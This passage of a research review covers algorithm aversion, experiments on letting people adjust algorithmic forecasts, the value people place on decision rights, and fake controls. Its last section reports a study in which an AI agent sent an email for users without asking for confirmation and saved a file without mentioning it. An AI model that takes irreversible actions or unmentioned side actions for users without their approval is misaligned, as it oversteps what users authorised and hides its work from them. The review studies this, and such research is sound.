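*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also reports more appreciation when the AI was a physical robot rather than an intangible algorithm, when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and in countries with low unemployment. It reports more aversion in countries with high levels of education and internet use, so unfamiliarity with technology is unlikely to be a general explanation for it.

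Zehnle and colleagues examined some of the same features in a collection of consumer studies. The table below uses the results in *Descriptive Statistics*, where a negative number means people responded better to the human.

| What differed between studies | Average effect | Clearer than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's performance compared with the human's | Worse −0.53; equal −0.23; better −0.11 | Yes, between worse and better |
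| AI's autonomy | Extensive −0.28; limited −0.05 | Yes |
| Whether each participant judged both AI and human | Both −0.38; only one −0.19 | Yes |
| Period | 2015–2019 −0.42; from 2020 −0.12 | Yes |
| Type of task | Subjective −0.26; objective −0.19 | No |
| Consequences of the decision | High −0.28; low −0.17 | No |

The two meta-analyses differ on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger aversion to robots than to algorithms (−0.83 versus −0.24), but from only 13 results. Their comparison of subjective and objective tasks gives little support to the pattern in the dating advertisements. Both meta-analyses found that AI does worse when each participant compares it directly with a human.

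People were still mildly averse to AI that performed as well as the human, so distrust of its accuracy does not fully explain the aversion. When the AI performed better, the remaining aversion was too small to distinguish from zero. That estimate comes from 35 results, and participants in most studies were not told how the AI's performance compared with the human's.

The change over time is large. Among results from 2020 onwards, people's beliefs about AI were neutral on average (0.02), while their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still slightly favoured humans. Zehnle and colleagues describe the resistance as rapidly changing and often a product of how researchers study it. Study methods may also explain part of the trend, because researchers in 2022 did not ask the same questions about the same systems as researchers in 2016.

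### What people do with current AI

Neither meta-analysis covers today's language models. The latest articles listed in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* are from 2022, and the latest in *Descriptive Statistics* are from 2023. For current systems, researchers more often ask whether people take an AI's advice when it is good and ignore it when it is bad. The same person can make both mistakes, rejecting good advice on a subject she knows and accepting bad advice on one she doesn't.

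In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this question with an AI that sometimes declines to answer. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision. The other group's AI told them that it advised selectively, and it gave no advice on some decisions, which the researchers chose at random. The quality of the advice was the same for both groups. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

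Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the AI's advice when it sometimes stayed silent, while those who thought they knew little tended to accept less. An average across all participants would have hidden both responses.

When the AI always gave advice, the self-described experts also accepted less of it as the decisions went on. They could not have been reacting to errors, because the advice was always sound and nobody received feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort experts spend repeatedly checking the advice against their own opinions. People who feel less competent have less of an opinion to reconcile with the advice, and without it they face a hard decision alone. The evidence for this explanation is statistical, because the experiment varied the AI's silence and did not directly vary the effort. If the explanation is right,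 an AI that never makes a mistake can still lose expert users by advising them too often.

The same division appears in earlier research. Experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices often follow poor ones without enough scrutiny. Experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicts their first diagnosis, and less experienced ones are more easily misled by incorrect advice. In one field study, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI because dealing with its input was too demanding. The 2026 comparison of West Point with the general public also suggests that underuse is still common.

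Across pooled studies, the typical finding has shifted from clear aversion to near neutrality, with a slight preference for humans. There is good evidence that people who doubt their own competence rely too much on algorithms and that more confident people underuse them. No comparable pooled estimate exists for current language models, so it is too early to say that over-reliance is now more common than underuse.

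### How much demand can rest on dislike?

People's general dislike of algorithms appears too weak and too variable to support the first step of the market argument, that people dislike algorithms whose output they cannot influence. It averages −0.12 in the more recent consumer studies and is hard to detect when AI outperforms the human. A company could reduce much of the remaining dislike without giving users any control, by improving its product, publishing its accuracy or describing the task differently.

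The effect of autonomy supports the argument better. People showed little or no aversion to AI with limited autonomy and a clear aversion to AI with extensive autonomy, roughly as the argument implies. But the comparison is across different studies, and the more autonomous systems may have been used for riskier tasks. Results for transport, for example, averaged −0.80, though there were only seven of them.

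People may also avoid algorithms because they are attached to their own judgement. In the airline task, 12 per cent of participants preferred a stranger's forecast to the algorithm's, and 34 per cent preferred their own. If the 12 per cent are people who would choose any human over the algorithm, the other 22 percentage points are people who trust the algorithm over a stranger but themselves over the algorithm. This second group is the most likely to want an algorithm they can adjust, which the experiment did not offer.

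## Does letting people adjust an algorithm make them use it?

In the 2015 experiments, people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none of them. Someone who trusted the model but trusted herself a little more couldn't combine its forecasts with her own. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that this was partly why people avoided the model. If people reject a model because they know it will make mistakes they can't correct, they might accept it once they can change forecasts that look wrong.

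People who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse. But slightly worse forecasts can still be more accurate than those a person makes alone, so average accuracy could improve if enough people switched to the algorithm. The researchers tested this in three experiments, published online in 2016 and in print in 2018.

### Four ways to offer the same model

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory forecast the percentiles that 20 real high school students had scored on a standardised mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of thousands of students, using the same nine facts, and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They did not see any of the model's forecasts before deciding whether to use it. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles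 or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and those with an average error above 25 received no bonus.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The locked group chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's unchanged forecasts for all 20 students. A second group had the same choice but could shift each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. A third could change the model's forecasts for 10 of the 20 students by any amount. The fourth group, instead of choosing, saw the model's forecast for every student and then entered any number they liked.

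Only 32 per cent of people who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it. When people could shift the forecasts by 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose the model, and when they could overrule half of them, 73 per cent did. A supplementary study with a different forecasting task gave the same result.

People who chose an adjustable model stayed fairly close to its forecasts. They moved them by about 5 percentiles on average, whether they could shift all of them a little or replace half of them entirely, and by 8 when they had complete freedom. The locked group's own forecasts, which they made without seeing the model's, differed from the model's by nearly 19 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who see the model's number first become anchored to it. If so, even someone with full formal control over a forecast may end up close to the algorithm's answer.

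The locked group made larger errors and earned less than each of the other three groups. This was because more of its members relied on their own forecasts, not because they were worse at forecasting.

### How little is enough?

Study 2 tested how small the permitted adjustment could get before people lost interest. The researchers recruited 816 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the same students and model. One group chose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they couldn't change. In the other three groups, people who chose the model could shift its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

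Among people who could not adjust the model, 47 per cent chose to use it. The figure was 68 per cent among those who could adjust it by up to 2 percentiles, and 71 per cent in both groups allowed larger adjustments. Allowing 2 percentiles of adjustment raised uptake by 21 points, and allowing 10 raised it by only 3 more, a difference that could easily be chance. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the outcome but not greater control.

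The payment rule makes it more surprising that uptake hardly changed with the size of the adjustment allowed. Suppose the model errs by exactly its advertised average of 17.5 percentiles, which earned a bonus of 20 cents. A participant who always shifted forecasts in the right direction by the full amount allowed could cut the average error to 15.5 percentiles with a limit of 2, but would still earn 20 cents. With a limit of 5, the error could fall to 12.5 and the bonus rise to 30 cents. With a limit of 10, the error could fall to 7.5 and the bonus rise to 40 cents. Few participants can have calculated this, but anyone who mainly wanted to correct the model's mistakes should have noticed that 2 percentiles would not correct much of a 17.5-percentile error.

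People also adjusted forecasts by less than they were allowed to. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by 5.0 percentiles on average when the limit was 10, by 2.6 when it was 5 and by 1.3 when it was 2. This surprised the researchers, who expected people with the tighter limits to adjust by nearly the maximum, since people with the limit of 10 evidently wanted to move forecasts by about 5. Perhaps participants took the limit as a hint about how large a sensible correction would be. If so, whoever sets the limit influences how much people adjust even when they stay well within it.

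People may be more sensitive to the size of the limit than these results suggest. With about 208 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap of as much as 12 points between the widest and narrowest versions. The researchers did not test limits below 2 percentiles or above 10, and they acknowledge that a limit of 1 might put people off or a limit of 20 might attract more of them. Each participant also saw only one limit, which made it hard to judge whether 2 percentiles was a lot or a little. A customer comparing two products side by side might care much more about which one lets her adjust more.

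### After people have used the model

Participants in the first two studies chose whether to use the model before they had any experience with it. Study 3 examined what people think of an adjustable model after using it, and whether they keep using it after learning how well it performed. All 818 participants, recruited online, had to use the model for a round of ten forecasts. Half could not change its forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely.

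People who could adjust the model's forecasts were clearly more satisfied with the process than people who used the locked model, and about equally satisfied whether their adjustments were limited or unrestricted. The groups differed much less in their confidence that the method had performed well, and those differences could be due to chance. Being able to adjust the forecasts seems to have made the work more pleasant without making people much more confident in the results.

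The participants then learned their average error and their earnings, and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Everyone could pick the locked model, an adjustable version of it, or their own forecasts alone. The adjustable version had the 10-percentile limit for some people and no limit for others. In every group, more than 80 per cent chose the model in some form. Between 51 and 74 per cent chose the adjustable version, 10 to 32 per cent the locked one, and 11 to 19 per cent their own forecasts.

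Study 3 is better evidence than Studies 1 and 2 for the second step of the market argument, that people choose adjustable algorithms over locked ones. In the first two studies, people chose between one version of the model and their own judgment. In Study 3, each person could choose either version at no extra cost, and most chose the adjustable one. However, nobody chose between limited and free adjustment. People who had worked under the 10-percentile limit chose it again about as often (53 per cent) as people who had worked without a limit chose free adjustment again (51 per cent).

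Study 3 also shows that people will sometimes keep using an adjustable model after they learn that it makes errors. However, the feedback was milder than in 2015. Participants saw a single average error for the round, whereas the earlier volunteers saw the true result after every forecast and could see the model err repeatedly.

One result seems to conflict with the others. Thirty per cent of the people who could adjust the model in the first round, however much they were allowed to change it, chose the locked model for the second, compared with only 12 per cent of those who had to use the locked model in the first. Those who had adjusted the model also rated its accuracy higher relative to their own. A company might hope from this that letting customers adjust a model for a while makes them more willing to accept one they can't adjust.

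Dietvorst and colleagues point out in a footnote that people with the locked model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they received no feedback on how good they were. People whose adjusted forecasts missed by 21 percentiles could compare that with the model's advertised 17.5 and conclude that their adjustments were doing harm, while those with the locked model could still imagine that they would do better. The difference between 30 and 12 per cent may therefore come from what people learned about their own forecasting rather than from goodwill created by having control.

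The average errors in the second round were as follows:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjustable by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Locked model | 18.20 |
| Model, freely adjustable | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 |

The first two are too close to tell apart. Because people chose their own method, the table could partly reflect who chose each one. Two other comparisons avoid that problem. In the first round, when methods were assigned at random, free adjustment led to significantly larger errors than the locked model, and limited adjustment fell in between. In the second round, people who could choose the limited version made smaller errors and earned more than people who could choose the free one. A tight limit gave people most of what they seemed to want from control and reduced accuracy only slightly.

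### Share prices and rented bicycles

Two German teams have since repeated the central comparison with other tasks. At Ostfalia University of Applied Sciences, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, asked 157 students to forecast a share price in ten periods. The price depended on four known factors and a random element. A "forecasting computer" made the best possible use of the known factors but could not predict the random element, so it was visibly imperfect. When students could not adjust the computer's forecasts, 44 per cent chose it over their own forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to €5, on a share worth about €100, 69 per cent chose it. The average adjustment was €2.11, less than half the maximum.

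In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues ran what they call a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different materials. They preregistered it by publishing their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 rentals, and the model was off by about 80. Among participants who could not adjust the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use it, compared with 73.9 per cent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles.

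The limits in these experiments are easier to compare as a share of the model's average error:

| Experiment | Largest permitted adjustment | As a share of the model's average error | Chose the model when locked | Chose it when adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
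| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bicycles | 63% | 51% | 74% |

Study 1 found by far the largest effect, but the later experiments suggest that the usual effect is smaller. In those, letting people adjust the model raised uptake by 21 to 25 percentage points, with no sign that a more generous limit on adjustments raised it further. Assuming that everyone who would use a locked model would also use an adjustable one, about half of the participants would use either, about a quarter would use only an adjustable one, and somewhat more than a quarter would refuse both. The group that would use only an adjustable model is large enough to matter to a seller.

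Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), however, report only partly confirming the benefit, and note difficulties in reproducing it. Their paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated an earlier experiment on adjustable output with participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, both recruitment sites. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), an earlier account of the work, discusses the problems of repeating such studies with crowdsourced participants on the two sites. The 2023 study is the closest to a failed replication, and it makes the effect look less dependable than the table suggests.

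Adjustability still compares well with other remedies for algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments, puts the average effect of all remedies at 0.23, on much the same scale as Cohen's d. Converted from percentages in the usual way, the effect of adjustability in Study 2 and the two German experiments is between 0.5 and 0.6, more than twice as large. But the meta-analysis also found an average effect of 0.55 for remedies that change the setting in which people encounter the algorithm, and the most promising ones it identifies give users no control. These include mentioning how many other people found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Both are cheaper ways for a seller to attract customers than letting them adjust the algorithm.

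### Would an explanation do instead?

People may want to adjust an algorithm because they can't see how it reaches its answers. If so, a company could show them how the model works instead of letting them adjust it. Bohlen and colleagues tested this by showing half of their participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, raised or lowered the predicted number of rentals. Their model adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so the charts showed how it actually worked rather than an approximation.

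The charts made little difference to whether people chose the model. Among people who had a choice, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the charts chose it, compared with 60.2 per cent of those who had not. Being able to adjust the model also affected people's errors about as much with the charts as without them.

The study was too small to distinguish the 4-point gap from zero or to rule out a useful effect. The data are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about −10 to +18 points. Participants with the charts made slightly smaller errors in every condition, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. The charts also may not have been a strong test of explanation, because participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and because the charts described the model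 in general rather than explaining a particular prediction.

Other research on explanations is mixed. Bohlen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people were no more willing to follow a simple, interpretable model than an opaque one, and a 2019 study in which aversion fell when people understood the model's reasoning. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, found that explaining a forecast made practitioners rely on it slightly more, by about the same amount whether it came from a human or an algorithm. There is no good evidence yet that explaining an algorithm's result can replace letting people change it.

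### Choosing how the algorithm works

A user can also influence an algorithm before it produces an answer, by choosing what information it uses, how it weighs that information, or which method it follows. Researchers call this process control, as opposed to control over the output. The difference matters to a company because process control leaves each result to the algorithm. It also matters to the user, who makes her choices once and must then accept the results.

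Gubaydullina and colleagues let a third group of students, if they chose the forecasting computer, decide once which of four levels of weight it should give to investors' mood. In this group, 58 per cent chose the computer, compared with 44 per cent when it was locked and 69 per cent when students could adjust its forecasts. The researchers conclude that influence over the output works better, because only the students who could adjust the forecasts differed significantly from the locked group.

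The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With about 50 students in each group, the 11-point gap between the two kinds of influence could easily be due to chance. The students also knew that investor mood had only a medium effect on the share price, while the other three factors had strong effects. They may have turned down process control because this setting was minor, rather than because they disliked process control in general. Those who did use it were no less accurate. Their forecasts were off by €13.30 on average, compared with €13.40 for users of the locked computer and €13.52 for those who adjusted its output. Students who relied on themselves were off by €18.28.

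Cheng and Chouldechova tested two forms of process control. Letting people choose the algorithm that would learn from the data reduced aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. The finding about inputs agrees with the Ostfalia result. People who controlled both the process and the output were no more willing to use the model than people who controlled only one. Similarly, in Study 2, a little control raised uptake and more control added almost nothing.

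Older work on business forecasting software also suggests that letting users select the model and set its parameters can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter the forecasts afterwards, according to a summary in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024). Users often fail to pick the best model but are good at avoiding the worst. If that holds generally, giving users this control over the model could reduce accuracy less than letting them change each result.

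The players in *Controllable Complementarity*'s cooperative game also had process control, and their preference for the controllable partner held even in an analysis that accounted for their scores with each kind of partner. They could see their settings change the partner's behavior, whereas the student who chose a weight for investor mood could not easily tell what her choice had done. People may value influence over the process only when they can see its effects, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

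Because users' changes can make forecasts worse, Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest research into giving people only the illusion of control over the process. They also cite a report that people accept a hotel-recommendation algorithm more readily when it adds some less suitable rooms to the options. Such a feature would count as a success in all these experiments, because they measure uptake. But it would not satisfy the fourth step of the market argument, which requires that the user's actions change the outcome.

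### Professionals, chatbots and agents

The participants in these experiments were students and online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues thought studying professional forecasters would be especially informative. The security professionals in the experiments by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to any advice, so professionals might insist on more than 2 percentiles of adjustment, or use all the adjustment they are allowed.

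Kotzian and colleagues studied practitioners but did not compare locked and adjustable algorithms. Participants received two forecasts, one from a human and the other from either a second human or an algorithm, and used them to write their own forecast for a superior. Everyone could therefore depart from the algorithm as far as they liked. The researchers found very little aversion under these conditions. They argue that the usual experiments exaggerate aversion by making people give up a forecast they have worked on and feel they own.

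That objection has less force against Studies 1 and 2 and the two German experiments, because participants there chose before they had made any forecasts. But the practitioner study raises the question of how often people outside the laboratory face a locked algorithm. A manager who receives a sales forecast can usually write down a different number, so adjustability is normal for her. The low uptake of locked models in experiments is therefore better evidence of how much people dislike an unusual restriction than of how much extra they would pay for adjustability. Being able to change the forecast also does not guarantee that she will use the algorithm well. Kotzian and colleagues found that an algorithm had to beat the alternative by much more than a human did before people noticed that it was better.

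None of these experiments used generative AI. Chatbots, its most familiar form, already let people adjust the output, since someone who asks for a letter can rewrite every line before sending it. Competing chatbots all allow this, so it gives customers no reason to prefer one over another. AI agents are closer to the locked model, because an agent may act before its user has seen what it will do. If the experimental results also hold for agents, even modest control, such as a spending limit or a pause for approval, could persuade a substantial minority of reluctant users to use them, provided those users see it as having a say in the result.

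## Why do people want to adjust it?

A bakery manager who receives a forecast that she will sell 400 loaves tomorrow might change it to 420 for several reasons. She may have noticed that the program tends to guess low. She may know about a street festival that is missing from the program's data. She may think the size of the order is her decision, regardless of who would make it better. She may want tomorrow's result to be her own work, whether it is good or bad. Or typing in a number may make her feel in control, in which case she would be just as content if it didn't change the order.

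Her choice of an adjustable program over a locked one isn't enough to identify her motive, because all five motives would lead her to make it. The motives differ in how much control she needs and in whether she will still want it when the program improves.

| Motive | How much control would satisfy it | What should happen as the algorithm becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Enough to remove a typical error | Demand falls |
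| Using knowledge the algorithm lacks | Free adjustment in the cases where the user knows something extra | Demand falls only if the algorithm gains that knowledge |
| Holding the decision right for its own sake | The final say, even if the user rarely changes anything | Demand persists, but acting on it costs more |
| Owning the credit or blame | Any contribution that lets the user call the result hers | Demand persists |
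| Feeling in control | Any visible control, including one that does nothing | Demand persists |

People who want to correct errors or add their own knowledge should care how much they can change the algorithm's output, while those who want credit or a feeling of control may be satisfied with a very small change. The argument that there is a market for adjustable AI depends most on people who value the right to decide for its own sake, because they will still want that right when the algorithm improves, and a token adjustment won't satisfy them.

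### Errors and missing knowledge

Dietvorst and colleagues designed the adjustable forecasts with the error-correction motive in mind. That motive fits their results only loosely, because almost as many people chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts by at most 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. A participant who worries about an absurd forecast may like knowing that she can change it, without considering whether she could change it enough. But then being able to adjust the forecast mostly reassures her, and her motive is close to wanting only the feeling of control.

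Private knowledge probably does not explain the same results, because participants saw only the facts that the model used. A participant who had recently left school might still have believed she could interpret a student's record better than a formula could.

Outside the laboratory, people often have information that the algorithm lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues note that when this information is important, large adjustments sometimes improve accuracy and a tight limit may not help. Sunstein and Gaffe list the belief that certain experts have unique knowledge as one cause of algorithm aversion. The bakery manager who knows about the festival may need to add 150 loaves, so permission to add only 8 would be nearly useless to her. People may therefore be indifferent to the size of the limit only in tasks where they have no information that the model lacks.

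### Adjusting another person's forecasts

If people want to adjust an algorithm because it is a machine, they should be less interested in adjusting forecasts from a human. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this in Study S5, in the supplement to their 2016 paper. Some of the 2,014 participants could use forecasts from a statistical algorithm, and others could use forecasts from a past participant with no special expertise. The researchers told both groups that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles.

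| Source of the forecasts | Chose them when locked | Chose them when adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 21% | 41% |
| Algorithm | 46% | 69% |

Letting people adjust the forecasts raised uptake by 20 percentage points when the forecasts came from a person and by 23 when they came from an algorithm. The odds of choosing the forecasts rose by a factor of about 2.6 in both cases. People therefore want to adjust human forecasts too, at least when the forecaster is an ordinary participant. They may feel differently about changing a recognised expert's forecasts.

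This result changes the first step of the market argument, because people in this experiment seemed to object to being bound by anyone else's forecasts, and dislike of algorithms seemed to play little part. At the same advertised accuracy, more than twice as many people chose the locked algorithm as chose the locked person. More people also chose the locked algorithm than the adjustable person, though that 5-point difference could be due to chance.

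Dietvorst and colleagues think people wanted to adjust the forecasts from both sources because they expected both to make mistakes. People who value the right to decide for its own sake would behave the same way, because they would not want to hand their forecasts to a stranger or a formula. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment in which people must give something up to keep control and correcting errors is not the reason to keep it.

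### What a decision right is worth

Economists have run experiments to measure how much people value the right to make a decision, mostly to understand why managers are reluctant to delegate. Someone may keep a decision for herself only because she expects to decide better. To measure how much she values the right itself, experimenters have to subtract the value of the outcome she expects.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision, apart from its outcome. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it to another person. At that point, each option amounted to a gamble with known prizes and chances. They later asked the same participant what each gamble was worth to her when no decision came with it. If she cared only about outcomes, she should have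 valued the two gambles equally. Most participants valued the gamble from delegating more highly, which means that they had required compensation for giving up the decision. Risk aversion can't easily explain the difference, because it affects a participant's valuation of both gambles.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured what people expected. Participants looked briefly at questions from two logic and reasoning quizzes, one they would take later and one a partner would take. They estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. They then made a series of choices between two bets, which they had not known about when making their estimates. In each choice, one bet paid $20 if the participant answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question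 correctly. The screen showed her both estimates.

Anyone who wants only money should bet on whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be correct. If a participant gives herself a 50 per cent chance of being correct and her partner a 55 per cent chance, but still bets on herself, she gives up 5 per cent of $20, or $1 of expected winnings, to have the payment depend on her own answer. The method also separates a desire for control from overconfidence, because a participant who overrates herself will state a high chance of success, which makes betting on herself sensible given her beliefs.

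Participants' own estimates implied that they should bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of choices, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. On average they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

People differ widely around that average. Owens and colleagues' 2012 working paper reports a smaller gap in choices (59.9 against 56.3 per cent) but the same premium. It puts the average at between $0.62 and $1.19 on a bet worth about $8. The lower figure assumes that anyone who never made a costly choice places no value on control. On that assumption, of the 69 students whose choices followed a consistent rule, 45 placed no value on control, 18 would pay to keep it and 6 would pay to avoid it. The 18 would give up about $3 each on average. They made up about a quarter of the group, similar to the share of people in the forecasting experiments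 who seem to accept a model only if they can adjust it. Nobody has tested whether these are the same kind of people, but a seller would do better to assume that a minority care a good deal about control than that everyone cares slightly.

Students' preference for betting on themselves also depended on how much worse that bet was. When their two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 12 percentage points more often than the estimates implied. When the estimates differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet. This is a reason to doubt that wanting control will keep people in charge of very capable AI. They may still want control, but they give up more by keeping it as the AI gets further ahead of them.

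In ordinary life people rarely see that cost in numbers. Another 22 students chose between bets while looking at the quiz questions, without first estimating any probabilities, and they bet on themselves somewhat more often than students in the main experiment. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it suggests that the main experiment understates how much people will give up to bet on themselves when they don't see the cost in numbers.

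A student might also bet on herself because she knows her own abilities better than a stranger's and dislikes the uncertainty. Owens and colleagues gave some students more information, including their partner's estimate of success, score on an earlier quiz, and the share of past participants who had answered the question correctly. The average premium per student did not fall. But when the researchers pooled all the choices made with the fullest information, students bet on themselves only 0.4 points more often than their estimates implied. The researchers attributed this to a few students who repeatedly bet on their partners. That group had only 26 students, so the experiment can't rule out that better information reduces the wish for control.

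If people are willing to give up money to keep control, their algorithm aversion may not be a mistake. Owens and colleagues argue that a person who loses money because of a false belief is clearly worse off, but one who gives it up to keep control may not be, since she gets something she wants in return. Sunstein and Gaffe similarly suggest that algorithmic decisions may have benefits and drawbacks beyond accuracy, and they class the desire for agency with people's intrinsic needs and sense of self. A driver who ignores her navigation app because she enjoys finding her own way is not making a mistake, even if she arrives ten minutes later.

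The sums in these experiments measure what people would pay to control a decision or a quiz answer that would otherwise be left to another person. They don't show what people would pay to keep a decision from an algorithm. People may also enjoy betting on their own quiz answers for reasons that have little to do with control.

### Credit and blame

People may want to adjust an algorithm because they want the outcome to come from their own actions. *Don't patronize me!*, a paper about an experiment on what it calls preferences for authorship, proposes that this wish explains several of these findings. A student who bets on her own answer and wins, for example, can feel that she earned the money. On this account, people give up money to keep control for the same reason, and they accept a superior algorithm once they can slightly change its prediction because the prediction is then partly theirs.

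The 2-percentile result fits a wish for authorship better than a wish for the right to decide. A participant who changes a forecast from 62 to 64 has decided very little, but she can regard 64 as her own answer. The paper also cites evidence that people dislike having others affect their payoff, but this would not explain why small adjustments are popular, because a participant who can move the model's forecasts by only 2 percentiles still leaves nearly all of her bonus to the model.

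None of the forecasting experiments directly tested authorship as a motive. A researcher could do so by varying whether the final forecast appears under the participant's name, or whether participants learn how much of the result was due to their changes. The online participants in the 2016 experiments had no colleagues to impress, so any credit they wanted was mostly from themselves. The motive could be stronger at work, where other people assign the credit.

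The wish to avoid blame could also discourage people from adjusting an algorithm. One of Sunstein and Gaffe's examples is an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong. If she adjusts a forecast and it turns out badly, her manager can ask why she changed it, but she can blame the software if she left it alone. Some users of business forecasting tools may therefore prefer a locked algorithm, since they can't be blamed for changing its forecasts.

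### Controls that do nothing

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described an illusion of control, in which people feel that making a choice gives them influence over chance events, such as a lottery. If this illusion explains why people like adjustable algorithms, a company could satisfy them with a slider that has no effect on the algorithm.

Later tests gave little support to the idea that choice alone produces the illusion of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same chance of winning, rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted. Simmons is also one of the three researchers who studied adjustable forecasts.

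People can enjoy control without believing it improves their chances. Owens and colleagues distinguish the illusion of control, which is a mistaken belief, from the control premium, which is a preference. The 2016 experiments fit this distinction, since adjusting the model raised people's satisfaction more clearly than their confidence.

Controls may not have to work to make people more satisfied. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) used interviews and an online experiment to study an experimental social media feed with settings. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings did anything. When a feed did not match what they had asked for, users often held themselves responsible, including users whose settings had random effects. A fake control can therefore benefit a company by pleasing its customers and leading them to blame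 themselves for the product's faults.

Other evidence suggests that companies can't count on this placebo effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, by Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, treats fake settings as a kind of deceptive design that works against what users intend. Satisfaction with a feed also may not predict which product people will buy.

Fake controls probably work best where people can't easily check them. A user who asks for more posts from friends can't tell whether the setting changed anything, because she doesn't know which posts she would otherwise have seen. But a forecaster who enters 64 would notice at once if the final record showed 62. The adjustments in the forecasting experiments were small but real and visible, and none of the experiments tested a version that secretly ignored the user's changes. Such a version could show whether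 people want to affect the forecast or just be asked for their input.

The placebo result means that the market argument can't rely on customer satisfaction as evidence of real control. Sellers of recommendation systems and news feeds have the most room to offer controls that only seem to work. If an AI agent had a fake "cancel" button, users would find out the first time they pressed it and the agent booked the flight anyway.

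### When an agent acts without asking

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what people regret when an agent acts for them. They asked whether users were unhappy because the agent produced poor work or because it did something they would not have authorised. They call the second kind of dissatisfaction delegation regret. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, for five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5. The average ratings were as follows:

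| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without asking for confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf," one student wrote. In the scheduling task, the agent produced a useful schedule but also saved a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

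Students had the least desire for the agent to ask first in the assignment check, which the researchers considered the highest-stakes task because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file. The importance of the task therefore doesn't explain the pattern. In the assignment check, the agent only told students which file was ready, and they could check its answer before doing anything. In the email task, it took an action that another person would see and nobody could reverse. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference matters most.

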